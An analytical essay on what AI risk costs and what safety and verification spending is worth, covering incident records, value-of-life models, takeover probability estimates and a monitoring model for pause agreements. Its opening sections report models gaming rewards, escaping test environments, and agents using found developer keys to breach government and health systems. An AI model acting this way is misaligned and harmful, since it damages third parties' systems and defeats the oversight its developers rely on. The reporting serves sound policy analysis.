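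Anthropic did some of its security work before its own incidents came to light. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, from April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost about $19 million, not counting the delayed features.

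In February the company also noticed early that a model was learning to game its rewards. It went back to a copy saved three days before and changed the training tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks.

Anthropic then tried to find out what would have happened without such checks. Researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several released models, did not behave as badly. Such experiments are valuable because people usually have to guess what would have happened. But this one used a concentrated set of bad tasks, so it shows what could happen in an extreme case. It doesn't measure how much harm the ordinary checks prevented, and the simulated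 attacks have no monetary cost to record.

These efforts missed the evaluations run by outside partners. A test environment that Anthropic thought was closed turned out to be connected to the internet, and Claude models attacked real systems. In October, after finding more unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It gave no cost figure. The main drawback of the suspension may be that a company knows less about a model at release if it can't test how the model behaves on the live internet.

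### Breaches of public systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." Neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have published what the response cost.

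OpenAI agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the US Department of Education. They also reposted information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The commission said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information, and the department found no effect on its systems (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

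Confirming that an incident caused no loss still takes work. Staff have to review the logs, brief officials and check whether the intruder left anything behind, and an agency usually pays for this out of its ordinary salary budget. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search that found four models that had reached the open internet. Even at one cent per transcript, a search of that size would cost $4.8 million.

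### Early and late discovery in cryptography

A digital signature proves that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when a Claude model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. For a 128-bit key, this cuts an attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Anthropic announced the attack in July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* and put the usage cost at about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

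Replacing cryptography already in use costs far more. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated in its 2024 *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* that moving the federal government's priority systems to quantum-resistant methods between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion. The estimate excludes national security systems and the private sector.

The $100,000 paid for finding a flaw, while the $7.1 billion pays for replacing old methods across thousands of systems, so the two figures don't show that early discovery is 71,000 times cheaper. Most of that replacement would be necessary no matter how carefully anyone had reviewed the old methods, because the threat comes from a new kind of computer. HAWK might also never have become a standard, and the government had already approved other quantum-resistant signatures in 2024. The $100,000 also leaves out the cost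 of searches that found nothing.

A fairer calculation uses the break-even rule. Suppose HAWK had a 10 percent chance of being adopted and then broken, and that replacing it would have cost $70 million, about 1 percent of the federal estimate. The expected saving from finding the flaw is then $7 million, so searches at $100,000 each would be worth paying for if at least one in 70 found a flaw this serious. Both inputs are guesses, but the search would still look cheap if they were several times too high.

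Researchers can catch such flaws early without AI. In 2022, human researchers used ordinary computers to break Rainbow and SIKE, two other candidates for quantum-resistant standards. Public review before adoption is a large part of why these flaws were caught early, and AI has made one part of that review faster.

Following a single flaw would give a cleaner comparison. Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge amount of software, gained a dangerous feature in 2013 that nobody recognized as a flaw until late 2021. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*. At $100 an hour, that would be $3.3 million. The board thought reviewers with better security training might have caught the problem in 2013, which would have taken perhaps a few days.

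AI is now adding to this kind of repair work, partly by finding existing flaws. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software when it announced that training had resumed. The hours other organizations spend fixing the flaw are a cost, but it would have been more expensive if a criminal had found it first.

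### Dependence on released weights

HAWK's designers could withdraw it because nobody depended on it yet, but a developer can't withdraw published model weights in the same way. A company that uses the weights can still delete its own copy. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees predicted in a report that removing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

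Congress has paid for a removal like this before. After it ordered small phone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, the Federal Communications Commission estimated in 2020 that replacing it would cost about $1.8 billion. The approved costs later reached almost $5 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion and didn't cover the rest until the end of 2024, so many companies kept using the equipment in the meantime.

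Replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing radio masts in rural Montana. A company that sends plain questions to a model may need only to change a few settings and test the results. A company that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around that model's particular behavior would have much more work to redo. Replacement could therefore plausibly take years across the whole economy, but would probably take less time for most individual companies.

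The estimate would also have to include what companies save in the meantime. If a cheap model saves a firm $5 million a year and costs $3 million to replace after four years, adopting it was still a good decision for the firm if nothing went wrong. The better argument for a rule is that the security risk falls partly on other people.

### How databases and insurers count

Incident databases count events rather than costs. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, group news reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles. It distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have caused it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. Some of that rise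 may reflect more AI use or more journalists looking for such stories. A chatbot's embarrassing answer and a fatal accident can each be one entry, so multiplying the count by an average cost wouldn't produce a meaningful total.

Insurers record the size of losses, but they sort them by type of policy. In 2024 criminals used AI-generated video of senior staff to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million. An insurer would normally record a loss like that as fraud. To find the losses due to AI, somebody would have to reread old claims and decide whether each loss would have happened without it.

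Many insurers would rather avoid AI risk than measure it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. These clauses also make the data on AI losses less complete, because excluded losses never become paid claims.

Surveys of cyberattacks come closer to measuring the cost of repairs. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organizations and found that a breach cost $4.44 million on average, counting detection, notification, response and lost business. Breaches at organizations where employees made heavy use of unapproved AI tools cost about $670,000 more. AI may not be the cause of that difference, since a company that doesn't know what software its staff use probably has other security problems. The average excludes the very largest breaches, which keeps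 it stable from year to year but makes it a poor guide to the worst cases.

### Losses missing from the records

Many incidents stay hidden because the victims don't notice them. Two companies that Claude models attacked during the outside tests learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, but by mid-October it had published only 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One case can affect several organizations, so we can't calculate the number of unpublished incidents from these figures, but a database built from public reports probably misses many.

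Researchers could estimate the missing incidents the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two teams search independently, one finding a incidents and the other b, with m on both lists, the total is roughly:

N = a × b / m

If a company's own review found 20 incidents, outside investigators found 10, and 5 incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, including 15 on neither list. The method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for everyone to find. It would also require companies to let outsiders search their records, as OpenAI has begun to do with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

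Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to record. The Florida complaint alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive harm, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. If ten million people each lost $20 worth of time or sleep, the total would be $200 million, but hardly any of them would sue or file an insurance claim. Early nuclear compensation had a similar gap. Small benefits are just as likely to go unrecorded, so unrecorded harms don't by themselves show that AI has done more harm than good.

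The largest possible losses may be absent simply because the record is short. If a disaster has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly risk that a clean record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 rule out only a yearly risk above about 53 percent, and almost nobody believed the risk was that high. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. Even eighty years without a nuclear war rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.7 percent.

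## Economic models of spending against an AI catastrophe

Economists estimate how much it would be worth paying to make an AI catastrophe less likely, starting from what people already pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. No such catastrophe has happened, so they have no recorded cost to use.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a safety measure that removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. The measure should prevent one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million for it. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it mostly from surveys and the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. It is a price for small changes in risk, and most people would pay far more to save a particular person.

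Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the $10 million that US agencies commonly use to the risk that AI kills everyone:

1. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person.
2. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $85,000 per person, so the $100,000 is more than a year's output.
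3. If the danger is spread over 20 years, people could pay $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP.

This is the most worth paying to remove the whole risk. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones compares the result with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people stayed home, to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. If a country accepted that loss for a 0.3 percent risk, spending a similar sum on a 1 percent risk doesn't look absurd, though Jones doesn't argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

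### Jones's model

The simple calculation leaves out how well the spending works. In Jones's full model, one person stands for the whole population and divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. After some years the danger arrives, and the person either dies or lives out a normal life. The risk that remains is:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the remaining removable risk. In the baseline, the first year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and the second cuts it to about 0.63 percent.

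With those inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results when Jones changes one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of that part removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
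| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

The baseline counts only people alive today. If Jones also counts one future generation of the same size, the answer rises to 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk. The amount worth spending each year averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones published the work as a book chapter, he kept the finding that at least 1 percent is justified in most scenarios. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), whom Jones told, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is."

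The 65 percent figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is a good idea. If he had let the risk vary between 0 and 0.2 percent, far more runs would have ended at zero spending.

The model multiplies the risk, the share of the risk that money can remove, and the value of a life, so the same percentage cut in any of them has the same effect. Halving the risk and halving the value of a life therefore both give 8.3 percent. Lowering the removable share produces the largest drop in the table because Jones cut it by 60 percent and the risk by only half. In practice, the important difference between the inputs is how wrong each could be. Jones's values for a life differ by a factor of three, while published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands, and nobody has measured the removable share.

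### A check from computer security

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied a similar choice on a smaller scale, which is how much a firm should spend to make a security breach less likely. Each dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without that spending, and that it is usually much lower.

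Suppose a firm's expected loss is $10 million and shrinks exponentially as the firm spends on security. If $1 million of security removes 63 percent of the loss, the firm should spend $2.3 million, because protection this effective is cheap. If removing 63 percent takes $3.7 million, the firm should spend $3.7 million, the most it should spend at any level of effectiveness. If it takes $8 million, the firm should spend only $1.8 million, and if it takes $10 million or more, the firm should spend nothing, because the protection would cost more than the loss it prevents.

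The proof assumes that the firm faces one threat in one period, cares only about average losses, and gets some benefit from even the first dollar it spends. Without these assumptions, the best level of spending can exceed the cap. If a $9 million system would eliminate a $10 million expected loss and anything cheaper would be useless, the firm should spend 90 percent of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) cites other exceptions and describes an extension in which the cap is based on everyone's losses instead of only the firm's. If the expected loss is $10 million for the firm and $90 million for outsiders, the cap rises from $3.7 million to $37 million. An AI developer that considered only its own losses would likewise spend too little.

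Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and public assets, so their result doesn't justify a 37 percent ceiling on national spending on AI safety. But it is a good test of Jones's model. His removable risk also shrinks exponentially and he also multiplies it by a fixed value, so the same cap should hold in his model.

By Jones's own calculation, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. The cap is 37 percent of that, or 22 percent of a year's GDP in total. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than twice the value of removing all the removable risk.

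The cause appears to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates what people give up. His August 2025 slides use the same equation. Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so his ten-year results apply to risks ten times as high. The best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. At the baseline risk of 1 percent, it is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

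The corrected model can still support large budgets, but it needs stronger assumptions. For spending 1 percent of GDP a year to make sense at a 1 percent risk, spending a full year's GDP would have to eliminate almost 90 percent of the removable risk, instead of half. Alternatively, counting one future generation would justify spending about 2.7 percent a year. The baseline no longer supports Jones's most striking claim, that a 1 percent risk to people alive today justifies such spending by itself.

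### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for the benefits of AI. They imagine an AI that can do all valuable work and takes over the important decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. Let W be the total well-being of all future years, discounted to the present. The planner is indifferent when:

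(1 − p) × W(with AI) = W(without AI)

In their baseline, the highest acceptable p is 0.28 percent (one passage misprints it as 0.0028 percent). The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 1, **1.5**, 2 | 45%, **0.28%**, 0.001% |
| Discount rate | 0.2%, 1%, **3%**, 5% | 0.08%, 0.22%, **0.28%**, 0.28% |
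| Growth with AI | 5%, 10%, 20%, **30%**, 40% | 0.11%, 0.18%, 0.25%, **0.28%**, 0.30% |

Varying growth and discounting changes the answer by a factor of three or four, while varying risk aversion changes it by a factor of tens of thousands. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and people already near that limit gain little from explosive growth and could lose everything. At 0.7 there is no limit, and with the baseline growth and discounting the planner would accept any risk short of certain death.

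Jones found the same pattern in a 2024 model, summarized in his slides. With risk aversion of 1, people would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, but with risk aversion of 2 or 3, they would accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates from disease, even the more risk-averse people would accept about 25 percent. Growiec and Prettner leave such medical benefits out of their main calculation.

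Growiec and Prettner's highest acceptable risk of 0.28 percent also depends on the level of consumption at which their model treats life as worth nothing. The published results fit a level of about one 47,000th of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for an American. Setting the level that low makes life at today's standard so valuable that the baseline in effect values one year of it at about 430 years of consumption. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, by Lashkari, puts the conventional value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six years of consumption. Using that value in Growiec and Prettner's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the highest acceptable risk to about 16 percent.

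Sixteen percent is still lower than some prominent researchers' estimates of the danger. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent and Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent. But the corrected figure no longer supports Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a reasonably cautious planner would reject AI unless it was almost perfectly safe.

They also calculate what people would pay to make AI completely safe. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up at least 10 percent to remove a risk of about 2 percent. They misleadingly present this second result as applying to the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk below 0.01 percent, some 200 times lower. The risk in their calculation is higher because they assume that an AI takeover has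 already happened, which their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a 0.5 percent chance.

### Disputes over the probabilities

Jones bases his estimates of the risk on expert opinion. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from LeCun's figure to the more than 95 percent given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. A group of successful forecasters put the risk at 0.38 percent.

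Breaking the risk into steps doesn't settle the matter. Growiec and Prettner multiply the chances that someone builds such an AI (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), and that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃) or go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each chance is one half, the total is 19 percent. But the values for each step were made up to match people's overall estimates, and quite different values can give the same total.

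Lashkari lists reasons to distrust the survey, including overconfidence and the framing of its questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who objected that many of the questions take an "existential-risk perspective." Forecasting contests have the opposite problem, because a prediction that humanity will survive can never be scored as wrong if no one is left to score it, as Growiec and Prettner note about the site Metaculus.

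In *I think we will be ok*, Gans disputes one argument for a high probability of catastrophe. If an AI would kill people only to protect itself, it has little reason to do so while they find it too valuable to switch off. This is a fair point about self-defense, but it doesn't address the first danger on Growiec and Prettner's list, an AI that is indifferent to people and takes the energy and materials they need and uses them for something else.

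Jones replies to all such doubts that people don't need to believe the risk is 90 percent to want to act, because 1 percent is enough. With the units corrected, 1 percent is too low to justify acting at his baseline effectiveness, but the survey's 5 percent is still high enough. The dispute over probabilities therefore matters more than he suggests.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, in which a planner who can't decide which of several probabilities is right prepares for the worst of them. People behave this way to some extent. A budget rule based on ambiguity aversion needs a limit, because a planner who took Yudkowsky's 95 percent estimate as the worst case could justify almost any expense.

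### What the money would buy

Even with a perfect estimate of the danger, a government would not know which projects to fund. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) asked how much risk each dollar would remove. The commenter also worried that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because people who work on AI safety already accuse one another of making things worse. Jones's equation can't represent that possibility, because in it more spending always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged.

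Some of the most discussed safety measures would also slow AI down. Jones treats safety as a separate purchase, but Lashkari points out that most of the proposals in one leading paper on AI risk would also affect AI development. The delay to medicines and other benefits would then have to be counted along with the spending. Gans says that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to reduce the risk. That is an exaggeration, because companies already pay for containment and monitoring, which should reduce some of the danger.

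In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of a percent of GDP, straightforward to justify, but he leaves open whether to fund safety research, slow development, or favor narrow systems such as medical AI. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for research. He also told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would change little. If so, more money for research would not solve that part of the problem.

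The value of a statistical life can at least set a standard for proposals. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,600. At $10 million a life, the program would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.086 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to about 0.91 percent. Assessing whether it would do that requires a specific plan.

### What governments pay to prevent extinction

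Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk, but doubts Jones's assumption that people consider extinction exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. She tested this assumption on asteroid strikes, a danger that governments already pay to reduce.

She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defense. She guesses that this halved the chance of a strike that would devastate the country, lowering it by about 12 in a million over ten years. Among 340 million Americans, that reduction avoids about 4,100 expected deaths, at a cost of about $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because his typical person is ten years older when the danger arrives. If people valued protection from AI at the asteroid rate, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth only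 $7,500 per person.

Chevalier offers two explanations. People may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense at all.

Free-riding is another obstacle, because preventing extinction protects every country, including those that paid nothing. A pandemic lockdown, by comparison, mostly protects the country that imposes it. Chevalier finds that the United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defense. She expects free-riding to be harder to overcome with AI, because a country that ignores the risk can also profit from faster development while others hold back.

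Governments have spent little on preventing catastrophes, but that doesn't show they were right to. Shulman and Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use for other policies justifies spending much more, even without giving special weight to the distant future. Their argument depends on finding measures that reduce the risk cheaply enough.

### Lives at risk and work to be done

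DOE's cleanup liability adds up the estimated costs of individual cleanup jobs, and an auditor can ask for the evidence behind each one, as KPMG did. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person comes to $34 trillion for the whole United States, about 63 times DOE's liability. But it measures what removing the risk would be worth, so it includes no jobs for an auditor to check.

DOE also learns how far off an estimate was whenever it finishes a project, but economists can't check their estimates of AI risk this way, because a short record without a catastrophe rules out few estimates of the risk.

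The method used to value a catastrophe can matter more than any input. By the earlier calculation, IAEA safeguards would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion nuclear war by one in 50,000. If the war killed 100 million Americans, the deaths alone would amount to a loss of $1,000 trillion, based on the value of a statistical life. Safeguards would then need to cut the yearly chance by only one in 5 million.

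## What to invest now in AI safety and verification

A government drawing up next year's budget has to find out what it already spends on AI safety and verification, and what more money would buy. This is a more practical problem than putting a value on catastrophe.

### Current spending

Companies will invest about $1 trillion in AI worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). This is capital spending, mostly on chips and data centers. The bank started with the spending plans of the largest US cloud companies, subtracted what they spent in 2022, before the boom, and added private and foreign companies. Two other methods, using profits and trade data, gave similar totals.

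Nobody publishes a comparable total for safety, and federal contract records don't help much. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* that agencies had committed $7.2 billion under contracts that mention AI. That total would include contracts for AI weapons as well as contracts to test them. The Defense Department accounts for almost all the contracts' potential value.

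AI companies don't report their safety spending separately either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, but this figure is a scenario input, not a measurement. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team responsible the next year. The best available figure for safety research covers only charitable grants, which came to somewhat over $100 million in 2024.

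| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide | $1 trillion in 2026 | Chips, buildings and other equipment |
| AI investment in the US | $581 billion in 2026 | The same |
| Federal AI contracts | $7.2 billion from September 2023 to March 2026 | Money committed under contracts that mention AI |
| Grants for AI safety | Over $100 million in 2024 | Charitable grants, not companies' own research |
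| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Government funding for the institute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $15 million in fiscal 2026 | One year's appropriation and half of a two-year loan |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the US government. NIST received $55 million for all its AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's share was $10 million, and IFP counts another $5 million from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million.

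IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the administration's AI plan. The 184 staff it proposes would cost $64.4 million, or about $350,000 each, including benefits and other employment costs. Adding 10 percent for overhead gives $70.8 million, and adding 18 percent of that for outside contracts and computing gives $83.6 million. Computing accounts for only $5.7 million of the total, enough for about 14 investigations like METR's into the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. A smaller center that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million.

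IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its center the same share of total government spending as Britain does. That looks too high, since Britain's £66 million would scale up to about $340 million. But there is little reason to scale up the British figure at all, because testing a dangerous model costs about the same in either country. At current exchange rates, £66 million is close to the $84 million that IFP recommends.

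The administration has asked Congress for much less. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, about enough for IFP's smaller center. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by 14 percent, which could leave CAISI with fewer colleagues to call on.

In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required." Congress still has to appropriate the money separately. The current stopgap funding law expires on December 11, according to Stand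 Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### A model of a pause agreement

A government won't pay more to monitor an agreement than the agreement is worth to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what this implies for two rival countries that agree to a 36-month pause in making their AI more capable.

One country starts six months behind the other. Either could cheat by running a secret program. If monitors find the program in time, the other country restarts its own and the race resumes. If they don't, the cheater gets ahead. The model uses these quantities:

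- **C** is the value to a country of an agreement that both sides keep, before it pays for monitoring.
- **R** is the value of a race between the two countries.
- **T** is the value of cheating and getting away with it.
- **w** is the response window, the number of months before a secret program succeeds.
- **m** is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret program.
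- **η** (eta) is what each country pays per unit of m.

The chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater therefore gets T with that probability and R otherwise. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of these is no more than C, which means:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

Here ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. Each country must also prefer the agreement to a race after paying for monitoring:

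m ≤ (C − R) / η

In Gan's baseline, C is 2.5, R is 1.0, T is 3.2 and η is 27, so ξ is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month to deter cheating. They will pay for up to 1.5/27 = 0.0556 a month, so an agreement can work.

At the lower figure, which is surprisingly low, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window. That is enough to deter a government that compares average outcomes, because it would lose so much if the race resumed, but not enough to satisfy a government that wants to be nearly sure of catching a cheater. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

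The agreement also gets harder to keep. Both countries continue to add chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can catch up faster. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In the baseline, the agreement fails once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

| Monitoring cost (η) | Shortest workable window | Agreement lasts until | With a two-month delay in restarting |
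|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| 27 | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| 54 | 13.79 months | Never starts | Never starts |

Month 31.8 is where the model stops applying, because by then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results a great deal. If the leading country expects to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If the lagging country has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start with the baseline monitoring cost.

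Whether an agreement works also depends on the risk of catastrophe. Gan's background scenario has an 80 percent chance of disaster if both countries race, compared with 40 percent in the baseline payoffs. With the scenario's risks, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

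The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a serious loss. In one of Gan's simulations, a cheating follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from that kind of cheating and need less monitoring.

### Research before an agreement

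Gan's model gives governments a reason to pay for verification research before they negotiate. When deciding whether to sign, each government compares the benefits of the agreement with the cost of the monitoring it still has to buy. Research it has already paid for doesn't count against signing, but paying for the same research afterward would reduce its gain from the agreement.

In the baseline, no agreement can start if the cost, η, is above 47. Research that lowered η from 100 to 60 would therefore achieve nothing by itself, while lowering it from 54 to 27 would make possible an agreement that lasts a year and a half. The model's units aren't dollars, so nobody knows what η is now, and the $400 million a year in the worked estimate for 50 data centers could be above or below the limit.

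Besides investing in cheaper sensors, a government could gain a lot by planning how it would respond to a violation, because a two-month delay in restarting shortens the baseline agreement by eight months. Better protection for secrets might matter as much, since Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the damage if inspectors learn too much.

Safety research can also make an agreement last longer. If both countries match the leader's safety research and can prove it, the pause becomes safer, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. But proving this could be difficult, because research that makes a model safer often looks like research that makes it more capable.

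### Paying to keep a choice open

Governments can pay for research now and decide later, when they know more about the risks, whether they want an AI agreement. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later "option value." Project Vela's seismic research had this value.

The worked estimate included $250 million for research and prototyping. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will want an agreement in five years, and a 20 percent chance that working tools will then exist only because of this research. The combined chance is 2 percent, so for the research to break even before discounting, the tools would have to be worth $12.5 billion when governments need them.

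At $170 million for each day the 50 sites stood idle, the research would pay for itself if it shortened a shutdown by 74 days. Discounting over five years raises the break-even point to 81 days at a rate of 2 percent and 103 days at 7 percent. The discount rate matters much less here than it did for nuclear cleanup because the wait is much shorter.

The case for installing equipment early is weaker. Monitoring hardware for the 50 sites and a trusted data center would cost about $1.1 billion. With a 10 percent chance of an agreement during the equipment's useful life, waiting saves $990 million on average. Installing it now would be worthwhile only if having it in place avoided at least 58 days of shutdown. With a 50 percent chance, avoiding about a week would be enough.

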